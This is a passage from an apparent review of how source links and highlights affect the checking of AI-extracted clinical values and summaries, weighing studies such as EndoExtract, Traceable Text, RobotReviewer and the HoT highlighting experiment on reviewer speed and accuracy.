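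Part of this gain probably comes from the scoring. Precision is calculated per chunk, so a four-sentence chunk with one relevant sentence counts as fully relevant, while the same four sentences cited separately would score one in four. Wang and colleagues used no patient records and left out statements with only one cited sentence. One line is often enough to support a laboratory result or an ejection fraction, so their finding is more relevant to values that depend on several sentences, such as a history of cancer treatment.

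The software doesn't have to highlight exactly the text that the model cites. The model could cite a paragraph, and the software could shade the relevant sentence lightly and the value more strongly. If the document's type and date stay visible above the text, the reviewer of the invented patient's record sees "ejection fraction 50%" together with "echocardiogram report, September 2026".

### On the original page or in an excerpt

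An excerpt next to the value is the quickest to read, and several fit on one screen. But it leaves out the surrounding text. The line "echocardiogram: ejection fraction 35%" looks convincing on its own, but a reviewer who saw it on the page might notice that it is in a paragraph of old history.

In *EndoExtract*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) chose to display the original page. Their tool extracts data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Before designing it, they watched two research assistants do the job by hand, with the report and a spreadsheet side by side. Opening a report took four or five steps through a private network and shared folders. The assistants then highlighted the same kinds of passages in each report before copying out any values.

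EndoExtract marks those passages automatically and opens the report beside the results table with one click. The designers kept the evidence out of the table so that users would read it in context and not confuse the AI's output with the original record. This is sensible, but they did not compare this design with one that shows excerpts. An excerpt that shows its date and opens the full page when clicked might offer most of the benefits of both.

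### Always visible or on request

A display can also keep the evidence hidden until the reviewer clicks. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tried this with AI summaries of patient records rather than tables of extracted values. When a user clicked on a summary sentence, the software opened the source note, scrolled to one sentence and highlighted it.

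The software chose that sentence as the closest match in the note by embedding similarity. It labeled the match "verified" if the cosine similarity was at least 0.70 and "unverified" otherwise. The team chose 0.70 after clinicians looked at matches during development, not through a formal validation. The label "verified" overstates what the score shows, since an outdated line can also score above 0.70.

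Between November 2023 and January 2024, 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians tried the display in video sessions of about 30 minutes. The two synthetic charts described an emergency visit for an ankle injury and several years of outpatient care. Participants thought aloud while reading and could check as many statements as they liked. They said that the display made checking easier without interrupting their reading, and that they wanted to verify only important or unexpected statements. When asked how likely they were to recommend the display, 22 gave a score of 9 or 10 out of 10, and six gave 6 or less.

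Their average score on the System Usability Scale was 86.25, which is high compared with 68, a common benchmark for an average product. People rate ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", from 1 to 5, and a formula converts their ratings to a score from 0 to 100. The score is not a percentage of tasks completed or errors found.

A score like this means that people found the display easy to use. This matters because busy clinicians tend to avoid awkward software, and a low score would have been a good reason to redesign the display. But the score doesn't measure whether anyone checked the right things or noticed a mistake. A display that scrolls to the wrong sentence could score just as well if its users didn't realise it was wrong.

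The study had no comparison group either. Participants who said that clicking was less work than using ordinary citations were comparing it with other systems from memory. Parambath and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how quickly or accurately people verified statements, or whether people detected unsupported ones. Hartman works for Abstractive Health, a company in this field.

Showing evidence only on request also relies on the reviewer to suspect an error. A clinician would probably click on an ejection fraction of 5%, but a wrong value of 35% would look unremarkable in a man with heart failure. On-request display therefore seems better suited to a doctor reading a summary before an appointment. For a registrar who has to confirm every field, the software could open the evidence automatically as each field comes up.

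### One span or several

Parambath and colleagues always showed one source sentence per summary sentence, even though a summary sentence could draw on several sentences in the same note. Participants called this sufficient. That may be true for simple facts, but a reader who sees one plausible sentence has little reason to suspect that another, such as a newer measurement, is missing.

More evidence also takes more attention. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey et al., 2026) tested a detailed display with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. The system breaks an AI answer and its source papers into individual claims, then shows which claims in the answer match claims in the papers and which relevant claims the answer left out. The comparison display was close to ordinary source highlighting. Users clicked on a sentence in the answer to see the original text behind it.

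Each participant used both displays while editing AI-written drafts of about 300 words. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against criticism. Average trust in the AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, was lower with PaperTrail (3.68) than with the simpler display (4.22). But people did not edit more with PaperTrail. The similarity between the draft and the final text, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler display, which was not a statistically significant difference.

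Over half of the participants mentioned time pressure. The suggested time was about 20 minutes per task, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to process a new question. Some people also found the screen cluttered, and usability ratings fell from 5.05 to 4.48. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had already excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who rushed through without using the tools or gave up on them because of delays. The remaining participants may therefore have been more patient than typical users.

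The editing measure has a serious weakness because it treats all edits alike. Someone who checks a draft and finds it correct should leave it alone, so unchanged text does not prove that people ignored errors. Correcting an extracted value is also much easier than rewriting an argument, so reviewers of clinical data might act on their doubts more readily. Still, the result is a reason not to use trust ratings as a substitute for measuring behaviour. It also shows that a display can both make people more cautious and score worse on usability.

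### Every field or only some

If reviewers check every field, nobody has to predict where the errors will be. But the research assistants in the EndoExtract study said their concentration faded during long sessions. A reviewer who is tired by field 120 may only glance at the last 65.

EndoExtract selects fields by type. The two assistants trusted measurements, such as the dimensions of the uterus, and doubted descriptions that required clinical judgment. Li and colleagues therefore made review mandatory for five interpretive fields:

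- the type of endometriosis
- nodules on the right uterosacral ligament, one of the ligaments supporting the womb
- nodules on the left uterosacral ligament
- obliteration of the pouch of Douglas, the space behind the womb
- deep endometriosis in the bowel

The tool fills in more than 150 other fields, which they call quantitative, without mandatory review. Users can still open and edit them.

Four experts (a sonographer, an epidemiologist, a health technology analyst and a research coordinator) then discussed the tool in a workshop, where the hands-on part covered a single report. Highlighted evidence made it possible to skim some sections instead of checking every item, but one worry raised in the workshop was that reassuring highlights would lead people to skim too much and miss errors. EndoExtract has no safeguard against this yet. Numbers were laborious to verify because the reader had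 to work out what each one referred to in the report. This difficulty doesn't justify exempting numbers from review, since it isn't evidence that they are right.

The same team's error study, *Who Fails Where?* (Li and colleagues), tested gpt-oss-20b, the model that EndoExtract uses, on 49 endometriosis reports with 185 fields each. The model got 92.7% of numeric values right, compared with 77.3% of categorical ones, so the assistants were correct that numbers were safer, but about one number in 14 was still wrong. Most of these errors were omissions or measurements that the model had not split properly into length, width and height. Simple automatic rules could catch many of them, so using such rules is safer than accepting numeric values unchecked.

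A bigger problem is that most of EndoExtract's 150 or more "quantitative" fields may really be categories, the type that the model got wrong most often. The 185 fields included only six numeric fields and two dates, against 157 categorical ones, so this would be true if EndoExtract uses a similar list. The model's overall accuracy was 86.0%, or about 26 wrong fields in an average report, while a research assistant working by hand averaged 98.4%. Mandatory review of five fields could correct at most five of those 26. Some of the 26 would be harmless differences in wording, since the scoring required a nearly exact match, but many real errors could still go unchecked.

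The ranking of field types does not carry over to other records, either. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes ACIE, a system at University Medicine Essen in Germany that searches a patient's whole record and cites passages for each value. Two nuclear-medicine physicians divided up and checked all 7,326 results for 99 lymphoma patients, including fields that the system had left blank.

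| Type of field | Endometriosis reports: correct | Lymphoma records: physician accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 97.3% | 84.3% |
| Number | 92.7% | 98.3% |
| Free text | 80.0% | 96.0% |
| Category | 77.3% | 98.6% |
| Table | – | 79.8% |

The two columns use different measures, so only the order within each is worth comparing. Dates were the easiest type in the ultrasound reports and almost the hardest in Essen. A date in a single report may only need the right format, whereas the Essen system often had to select the right event from years of documents. The tables were difficult for a similar reason, since they required a complete timeline of treatments or scans.

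The physicians in Essen accepted most of the extracted numbers, but 12 of the 15 they rejected were for one field, weight at diagnosis. Like current ejection fraction, that value has to come from a particular time. Reviewing any field for which the record may contain several candidates and the system has to pick one would be a better rule than trusting all numbers.

Blank fields need review too. When ACIE returned no date, the physicians agreed only 69.8% of the time that there was none. Sending only completed fields for review would have hidden these mistakes.

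Ten of the 74 fields accounted for 182 of the 253 rejections. A reviewer who checked only those ten would read 990 values, or 14% of the total, and find 72% of the known errors. About 1.1% of the unchecked values would still be wrong. This calculation overstates the benefit, because the ten fields were chosen after the physicians had reviewed everything. A hospital would have to review every field in a first batch, choose the worst ones, and keep sampling the rest in case the pattern changed. The real error rate may also be higher, because only one physician checked each value, with the system's answer and source in view, and any error that the physician accepted counts as correct.

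### Selecting values by confidence

Software can also choose which values to send for review by estimating how likely each one is to be wrong. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested this on a hard case: 13,859 values that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from shop receipts, of which only 49% were correct. Values with an identifiable source location were correct about 35 percentage points more often than those without one. Gurram also divided the credit for a match by the number of places that matched equally well, because a bare "2" can match in many places. The same penalty would make sense for a bare "50%" in a long patient record.

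Gurram's goal was to accept some values without review while keeping the error rate among them to 10% or less. Fitting a flexible confidence score and choosing its cutoff on the same documents makes the score look better than it is, and in Gurram's test this led to an error rate of 12.7%. Using separate documents for the two steps lowered the average to 9.6%, but only 32% of values then passed without review, and the error rate still exceeded 10% in nearly half of the random splits of the data. Errors tend to cluster in the same documents, so thousands of values provide less evidence than the same number of independent values would.

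Small clinical checks can mislead for the same reason. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), which concerns clinical trial protocols, reviewers agreed with the model on 35 of the 40 lowest-confidence items and on all 24 items in a random sample of the rest. The confidence score may have identified the items more likely to be wrong, but a sample of 24 without errors is still compatible with an error rate of about 12%, roughly the rate among the 40 lowest-confidence items.

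Disagreement between models may be a more useful signal. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted. They found errors in three of the 11 claims that a second AI judge disputed (27.3%) and in two of the other 89, which were chosen at random (2.2%). The gap is large, but it is based on only five errors. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) applied a related idea to invoices by comparing two different ways of reading the same document. In the highest confidence band, 99.1% of values were correct, compared with about 73% overall. Kumar works for a software company, and neither project used patient records.

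### Pointing to doubtful passages

Designers can also keep everything open to review and mark the parts that look doubtful. These marks need to look different from source highlights so that clinicians don't mistake a warning that evidence may be lacking for a pointer to the evidence.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds red flags to doubtful sentences in AI-written medical summaries and separately flags source text that the summaries omit. GPT-5-mini judges five times whether the source supports a sentence, and each judgment counts as 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none. The software flags the sentence if the average is at or below a cutoff λ.

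To choose λ, the developers use *n* summaries in which they already know the unsupported sentences. R(λ) is the share of these summaries with at least one unsupported sentence that the flags miss. They take the lowest cutoff that satisfies

*n* / (*n* + 1) × R(λ) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the risk they will tolerate. With α = 0.15 and 350 summaries, up to 51 may contain a missed sentence. Across five sets of documents, CARE flagged 8% to 24% of sentences and caught 83% to 95% of those that GPT-5 had labelled as unsupported. On 46 documents with labels from clinicians, it caught 88%.

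The 15% limit is an average over similar documents, so it does not guarantee the result for any one patient, and it would be too high for many clinical uses. CARE also checks only whether the source supports a summary, so one that repeats the outdated 35% could pass.

*SpanUQ* (2026) warns that marking doubtful text may also lead readers to assume that someone has checked the unmarked text. The risk is greatest for errors that a model repeats every time, because methods that look for inconsistent answers will rate them as certain.

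Experiments on such marks have had mixed results. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) cites earlier work in which highlighting uncertain words reduced over-reliance during information searches. But in the large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), word-level marks made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. Marks on uncertain relations led people to click fewer links and make fewer web searches, possibly because they treated the marks as a replacement for checking.

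Giving people something to do about each doubtful passage might work better. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and Zhuang, 2026) turned uncertain parts of long AI answers into a prioritised set of things to inspect, each with context and possible responses. The 18 participants checked answers more efficiently with it than with plain confidence cues.

The system in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) marks contradictions as well as support. It splits each summary sentence into claims, and a language model labels each one as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence. In one example, a summary states that Hurricane Harvey made landfall as a Category 5 storm. The display marks the sentence as partly contradicted and highlights two source sentences that give Category 4. A similar display could show the September report's 50% next to an extracted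 value of 35%.

Eighteen people from a university tested the system on collections of 60 news articles. They answered ten questions with each of three document layouts. On average, they got 6.33 right when the articles were in a plain list and 8.61 when the screen arranged them by their relation to the summary. Average time fell from 12.25 to 8.24 minutes.

However, the evidence highlights and claim labels were the same in every layout, so the experiment did not measure their effect. Most of the improvement came from questions about topics and relevant documents. The layout made little difference to the three questions about supporting documents, contradicted claims and unsupported claims. The screen already showed the model's labels for those questions, so participants may have copied the labels without checking them.

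## Checking values against a linked source: effects on speed and accuracy

Only a few studies have tested whether links to the source help by giving people the same task with and without them. Most involved patients, or researchers who extract data from journal articles, and the results disagree. In an experiment with patients, correct answers about AI errors were more than five times as common with links. In a randomised trial with researchers, links slowed the work and did not reduce errors.

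### What people miss without links

Links can only prevent errors that people would otherwise miss. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects published estimates of how many errors people miss. Two physicians judged whether clinical notes from the MEDEC test set contained an error, and their judgments were correct for 81% and 69% of the notes. These figures include error-free notes that the physicians correctly passed, so they don't show what share of the errors each one caught. In another study, twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of missing words, with individual results from 42% to 92%, although a careful reader could have noticed the omissions from the text alone.

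The evidence on AI drafts in real use is less direct. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker counted an average of 0.69 errors per AI-drafted reply to a patient, but 0.27 in the drafts that clinicians used. Clinicians seem to have avoided the worst drafts. The errors in the drafts they used were more often subtle, such as leaving out when the patient should seek further care. The counts don't show how many of these errors clinicians corrected before sending.

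*For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports a more encouraging result, with human review cutting clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words may be easier to catch than extraction errors because they often make nonsense of a sentence, whereas a sentence with a wrong ejection fraction of 35% still makes sense. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft.

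Clinicians can miss omissions even with the source document open. In Bedi and colleagues' study, three clinician co-authors compared AI summaries with the source to look for missing important content, and found only about half of it (50.4%).

### Patients answering questions about medical notes

The largest measured benefit of links comes from *Traceable Text* (2024), in which people answered questions about doctors' notes. The researchers recruited 21 people, 16 of them from a university's patient and family advisory council, and analysed results from the 20 who finished. The median age was 60.

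Participants saw an AI summary beside the original note. In the version with links, light blue shading marked each claim in the summary, and pointing at a claim highlighted the matching passage in the note in a deeper blue. GPT-4 wrote the summary, split it into small claims, and then matched each claim to a passage. Because it matched them after writing the summary, the links don't reliably show which passages it used to write each claim.

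The first four questions were about real errors GPT-4 had made. Some claims in the summaries contradicted the note, and others went beyond it. Each question had five options, and participants had to select every correct one, so a random guess had about a 3% chance of success. Everyone answered two of these questions with links and two without.

With links, participants got 28 of 40 answers right (70%), compared with 5 of 40 (12.5%) without. They were also faster, taking an average of 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. However, their confidence did not differ significantly between the two versions, so a hospital could not rely on reviewers' confidence to judge whether their checking worked.

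Another four questions used summaries that experts had already corrected, and the researchers told participants so. Participants answered 90% of these questions correctly with links and 75% without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment shows that links can help people find a contradiction they would otherwise miss. But the questions were about the incorrect statements, which made the task unusually easy because participants did not have to decide what to check. In ordinary use, most links lead to text that agrees with the summary. When medical residents reviewed 34 of GPT-4's summaries, they found fabrications in three and extrapolations in three. Readers who repeatedly find nothing wrong may well stop opening the links.

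The errors were also the kind that are easiest to spot with highlights, such as an extracted 35% next to a highlighted "50%". No question tested a statement that matched its linked passage but was out of date. Each summary covered only one note, and one participant asked for links to earlier notes too.

Clinical informatics fellows, doctors training in health information systems, checked 159 links from ten notes and judged 129 (81%) completely correct and 12 incorrect. The other 18 linked a phrase to one with a slightly different meaning, such as "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", an inflammation of the nose and throat that does not always cause both symptoms. Most of the incorrect links came from errors in the summary, for which the note contained no supporting passage. Other incorrect links led to only one of two relevant sentences.

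Correcting the summaries and links beforehand was slow. Experts typically took 10 to 25 minutes to validate a summary of about 150 words against a note of about 300, using comments in a Word document. At the study's rate of $60 an hour, that is $10 to $25 per note. The median patient in Fuchs and colleagues' cancer cohort had 202 reports, which would take about 34 hours to validate even at ten minutes each. Hospitals are therefore likely to show clinicians links that nobody has checked.

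### Pins that people place by hand

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which combine the results of all the studies on a question, also have to extract data from documents and check it. A program called Data Abstraction Assistant lets them link each extracted item to its place in a journal article. A person, rather than an AI, finds the supporting text and marks it with a pin, which a second person can follow.

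Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, set out the design of a randomised trial. Each pair of participants had one less experienced and one more experienced member. They worked on six articles, two under each of these approaches:

- **Verification with pins.** The less experienced person extracted the data and pinned the evidence for every answer. The more experienced person then checked the answers with the pins available.
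- **Ordinary verification.** The same two steps, without pins.
- **Independent double abstraction.** Both people extracted all the data separately, then compared their answers and settled the differences.

In their study *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, Saldanha, Smith and colleagues used forms with a median of 121 items per article. Missing and incorrect answers both counted as errors, and two of the investigators supplied the reference answers.

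*A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) reports results for 26 pairs. The share of items with errors was 17% with pins, 16% with ordinary verification and 15% with independent double abstraction. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 8% higher with pins than with ordinary verification (95% confidence interval from 1% lower to 17% higher), so pins had no clear effect on accuracy, and a large benefit is very unlikely. The odds were 12% higher with pins than with independent double abstraction, and the interval for that difference (3% to 22% higher) excludes zero.

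Verification with pins took 20 minutes longer per article than ordinary verification, with a wide interval of 1 to 40 minutes, but 46 minutes less than independent double abstraction. The time per article includes the first person's work, so placing the pins could explain the delay. At ten seconds per pin, 121 items would take about 20 minutes. Software that finds the source span would remove most of this work, so the result is weak evidence of how AI highlighting affects speed.

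The accuracy result is more relevant. The second person could go straight to the evidence for each answer, yet the pairs made no fewer errors. One likely reason is that a missing answer has no pin. Another is that a pin leads the checker to the passage the first person chose. If that person took a six-month result when the form asked for the twelve-month one, the number will still match the pinned text. A checker without pins has to search the article and may find the right result along the way. The trial did not test these explanations, but both would also apply to an AI system's highlights.

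A second person's check is still worth having, though it leaves many errors behind. Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, gives error rates from earlier studies of 34% to 36% for one person working alone, 16% to 24% when another person verifies the work, and 14% to 16% for independent double extraction. In a randomised trial, *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis*, study-level error rates were still 39.54% and 44.88% in the two groups after double-checking.

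### Software that suggests both an answer and its evidence

RobotReviewer is a program that assesses whether the design of a clinical trial could have distorted its results, for instance because patients knew which treatment they were getting. It rates four possible sources of bias and highlights the sentences in the article that support each rating. It is closer to clinical extraction than Data Abstraction Assistant is, because a person has to check both the suggested answer and the suggested evidence.

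Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, tested RobotReviewer with 41 volunteers, most of whom had worked on systematic reviews. Each volunteer assessed four articles in random order. Two already had RobotReviewer's bias ratings and highlights. For the other two, volunteers rated the trial and highlighted the evidence themselves.

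The average time per article was 755 seconds with suggestions and 824 seconds without, a reduction of 8%. The study's main estimate is a 25% reduction, with a confidence interval from 8% to 38%. It comes from a model that compares each person with themselves and uses ratios of times, so a few very long sessions have less influence. Times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 868 seconds in the assisted group, so the model probably describes a typical reviewer better than the raw averages do.

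Some of the time saved, however, came from not having to mark the evidence by hand. Reviewers who only check values would not save that time, because they don't mark evidence anyway. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the highlights from that of the suggested ratings, because participants always had both or neither.

Participants kept 301 of the 328 suggested ratings (91%) and left 202 sets of highlights (62%) unchanged. Some worried that reviewers would read only the suggested text. Soboczenski and colleagues respond that participants did more than approve the suggestions, because they spent more than 12 minutes on each assisted article and edited over a third of the highlights. This is reasonable evidence that participants read the highlights, but not that they caught wrong ratings, since someone can edit a highlight and still accept a wrong rating. The study did not compare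 the final ratings with a reference standard, although the articles came from published Cochrane reviews, which usually record such ratings.

*Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* (Jardim, Rose and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of RobotReviewer in two live projects at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. Six reviewers assessed 26 trials. Their individual ratings matched RobotReviewer's 83% of the time and the final agreed ratings 81% of the time. But the reviewers were told to read RobotReviewer's ratings, which may have influenced their own. In 4% of comparisons, RobotReviewer rated the risk of bias as low where the final rating was unclear or high. The researchers could not measure time savings because neither project leader wanted to include a group that worked without the software.

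ExaCT, an older program, extracts 21 items from reports of clinical trials, such as sample size and dose. For each item, it offers up to five sentences and highlights the relevant words. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* (Gates, Gates and colleagues, 2021) evaluated ExaCT on 75 trials with three experienced reviewers. Each reviewer extracted data by hand from a third of the trials and corrected ExaCT's output for a different third, so no one worked faster because they had already read the article.

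The median time per trial fell from 16.4 minutes by hand to 13.8 minutes with ExaCT. Across all 75 trials, the total fell from 21.6 to 17.9 hours, or 17%. Gates and colleagues attribute the time saved to finding the relevant text faster. The rest of the work was much like manual extraction because the output needed many corrections. For a typical item, at least one suggested sentence was relevant in 88% of cases, but the answer was fully correct in only 48%. For eligibility criteria, ExaCT never gave a fully correct answer.

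They also calculate a saving of 45% if ExaCT replaced the first of two reviewers. Most of that saving comes from having one person do the work instead of two, not from the highlights. They did not measure errors in the final data, so it is unknown whether accuracy would suffer.

### Language models as the first extractor

Newer trials have used large language models, which make fewer errors than ExaCT. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extraction with and without AI on 9,341 items from 63 studies in six ongoing systematic reviews. Versions of Claude from 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet extracted the data and a person checked the output, while other people extracted the same data without AI.

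The AI-assisted data were correct for 91.0% of items and the human-only data for 89.0%. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% with AI and 2.7% without. AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study, but in Gartlehner's breakdown, the median for a review of nerve blocks was 85 minutes with AI and 60 without.

This experiment replaced a human extractor with a model. It did not compare checking with and without source links, so it cannot show their effect. But the errors that remained after checking give a rough idea of how much links could help.

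| Type of error | Human-only, share of all items | AI-assisted, share of all items | What a link could show the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed data | 6.5% | 5.5% | Nothing, because there is no value to link |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.9% | 1.8% | The right number under a different heading, if the heading is visible |
| Incorrect calculation | 0.9% | 0.7% | The original numbers, if the link covers all of them |
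| Fabricated data | 0.5% | 0.8% | No matching text, or text that disagrees |

Fabricated data are the easiest errors to catch with source highlighting, and human checkers let about 75 such items through. But missed data made up about 60% of the errors in the AI-assisted group, and even perfect links for every extracted value would not have fixed those errors.

Elicit, a company whose software links each extracted value to a quotation, table or figure, reports a randomised trial across 5,100 data points. The software's hallucination rate was 1.0%, the same as that of experienced human reviewers. This rate does not count missed data, and because the trial compared software with people, it does not show whether the links helped anyone check values. Elicit also states that one-click links stop verification from using up the time that AI saves, but gives no checking times. *Evaluating a Large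 Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (June 2026) is a protocol for another comparison of AI-assisted and human-only extraction.

### Physicians reviewing charts

Physicians reading a patient's chart may behave differently from researchers reading a journal article, because physicians are used to relying on summaries. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians filled in questionnaires about heart patients. When they had an AI summary they could check against the record, they answered 69.5% of the questions from the summary alone.

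They relied on the summary alone 82.7% of the time for previous heart procedures, valve disease and dry weight (a patient's weight without excess fluid). For reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs, they did so only 27.6% of the time. The lower figure could reflect sensible caution, since an incomplete list of reasons could lead a doctor to prescribe a harmful drug. It could also mean that the summaries often lacked the answer.

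Access to the summary did not make physicians significantly faster overall. Those who used it more did finish sooner, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between use and completion time, where −1 would mean that the heaviest users were always the fastest. But physicians chose how much to use it, so those who work quickly may have been more willing to accept the summary. The relationship also varied considerably among physicians. A display can therefore make checking possible without saving time on average, if some users accept the summary without checking it and others go back to the chart anyway.

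### Why the results differ

Participants in *Traceable Text* had to compare the summary with the note, because copying the answer from the summary would get it wrong. The link was the quickest way to find the right answer. Someone using RobotReviewer or ExaCT could approve an answer without reading its evidence. So could participants in Nguyen and colleagues' HoT experiment, who accepted more wrong answers when the text had highlights. A review screen could follow *Traceable Text* by asking a question that the extracted value cannot answer. For an ejection fraction, it could ask for the date of the measurement, so that the reviewer would at least have to look at the report.

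Differences in speed depend largely on how long people would have spent searching. Suppose a reviewer needs *f* seconds to find the evidence for a value and *r* seconds to read and compare it. A person spends *p* seconds placing the link, and a share *x* of the links lead to the wrong place. A reviewer who follows a wrong link reads that passage, then has to search anyway. The average time saved per value is then

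(*f* + *r*) − [*p* + *r* + *x*(*f* + *r*)] = *f* − *p* − *x*(*f* + *r*)

In an example with invented but plausible numbers, a clinician needs 120 seconds to find an echocardiogram report in a large patient record and 5 seconds to read it. If software places the links, which takes no staff time, and one link in five is wrong, forcing the clinician to spend the full 125 seconds finding and reading the report, linking saves an average of 120 − 0 − 0.2 × 125 = 95 seconds. A reviewer who is already reading a journal article from start to finish may need only 5 more seconds to find an item in it. If a colleague spends 10 seconds placing a perfectly accurate link to that item, the team loses 5 seconds.

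This helps explain why a program that finds evidence can save so little time. When people fill in many fields from one document, they can read it once for all of them, so each link saves only a small part of the search. With ExaCT, reviewers' time per item fell from about 47 to 39 seconds. Source highlighting should save more time when the record is long and the fields are scattered across it, as in a cancer registry. The formula doesn't account for reviewers accepting wrong links, which would save time but reduce accuracy.

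Who places the link affects accuracy as well as effort. In the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, a person had read the article and marked the basis for each answer, so the linked text was likely to match the answer even when the answer was wrong. In the patient experiment, GPT-4 selected a related passage after making the error, so its links often led to text that contradicted the summary. A clinical system that extracts a value and quotes its source in one step may produce links more like the human abstractor's.

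The benefit of a link probably also depends on the reader's expertise. A patient may not know to look for the word "rhinopharyngitis", so a link helps them understand the term as well as find it. A cardiologist already knows where an echocardiogram report states the ejection fraction and would gain less from the link, but would be better at judging whether the linked text is relevant. In the Norwegian projects, Jardim and colleagues found that less experienced reviewers were generally more positive about RobotReviewer than more experienced ones, but both groups changed a median of one of its four ratings per trial.

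## When a wrong value comes with a convincing highlight

Highlights can make checking faster but also lead people to accept more errors. Nguyen and colleagues found both effects when they asked students to check answers tagged by their HoT method.

Researchers selected 120 answers from language models, half of them wrong. Some were solutions to school maths problems, and the rest were answers to questions about a short text. Coloured highlights linked facts in each answer to the same facts in the question. The researchers made a second version with the same wording but no highlights, and randomly assigned 63 university students to see one version or the other. Each student judged whether ten answers were correct, with up to two minutes for each.

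| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers that students accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights therefore accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without. They also accepted more of the right answers, but that increase was smaller, so the gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 51 percentage points to 39. The highlights had made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as less suspicious in general.

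Nguyen and colleagues give standard deviations but no significance test. A rough test, assuming that the two groups were about equal in size and that the deviations describe differences between students, puts the drop in rejecting wrong answers at about 2.6 times its standard error and the gain in accepting right answers at only 0.9 times. Such a drop would rarely happen by chance, but the gain easily could. The evidence for harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for better recognition of right answers.

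A scoring rule may have exaggerated both differences. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded the student's verdict on the answer as "incorrect". Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Each timeout counted as a correct verdict if the answer was wrong and as a mistake if it was right.

The wrong answers that students accepted seemed plausible. One question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter of a football game. The model counted two and did not highlight a third, which came at the end of the passage. Another answer used the right numbers from the question but left out the final subtraction. A third multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. A student who compared the highlighted facts with the question would have found no errors in them.

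### The same rates applied to 1,000 values

Suppose a system extracts 1,000 clinical values, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong, and the reviewers behave exactly like these students.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values accepted | 50 × 0.278 = 14 | 50 × 0.452 = 23 |
| Right values rejected | 950 × 0.212 = 201 | 950 × 0.155 = 147 |
| Correct judgements in total | 785 | 830 |
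| Review time | 17.3 hours | 13.1 hours |

With highlights, reviewers save 4.2 hours and make 45 more correct judgements, but they also miss about nine more errors. The share of accepted values that are wrong rises from 1.8% to 2.7%. Review with or without highlights is still much better than no review, which would leave all 50 errors in the data.

Whether highlights increase the total number of correct judgements depends on how accurate the model is. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the share of correct judgements as

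*P* = *M* × *H*c + (1 − *M*) × *H*i

where *M* is the model's accuracy, *H*c is the share of right answers that people accept, and *H*i is the share of wrong answers that they reject. Highlights make no difference to *P* when the gain on right answers equals the loss on wrong ones:

*M* × (0.8448 − 0.7882) = (1 − *M*) × (0.7221 − 0.5483)

*M* = 0.1738 / (0.0566 + 0.1738) ≈ 0.75

Highlights raise the share of correct judgements when the model's accuracy is above about 75% and lower it otherwise. Most models in the paper exceeded that threshold on most sets of questions, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would raise the share by an average of 3.3 percentage points.

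This total is a poor measure of a review screen for clinical data because, at 95% accuracy, there are 19 right values for every wrong one, so a small gain on the right values outweighs a large loss on the wrong ones. A reviewer who accepted all 1,000 values without reading them would make 950 correct judgements, far more than either group of students, but would catch no errors.

A reviewer who rejects a right value will probably search the record and find it again, which wastes a few minutes, but a wrong value that a reviewer accepts stays in the data. In this example, highlights prevent about 54 needless rejections and let through 8.7 extra errors, or about one extra error for every six rejections avoided. If each needless rejection wastes two minutes, the hospital saves about six hours altogether, or roughly 40 minutes of staff time per extra error. That might be a reasonable trade for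 a patient's smoking history in a large registry, but it would be a bad one for a tumour stage or a drug dose that a doctor is about to use.

### From students to clinicians

Clinicians might do better or worse than these students. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, so the students had good reason to stay alert. A clinician who finds one error in every 20 values, or every 100, would probably come to expect correct values and read less carefully.

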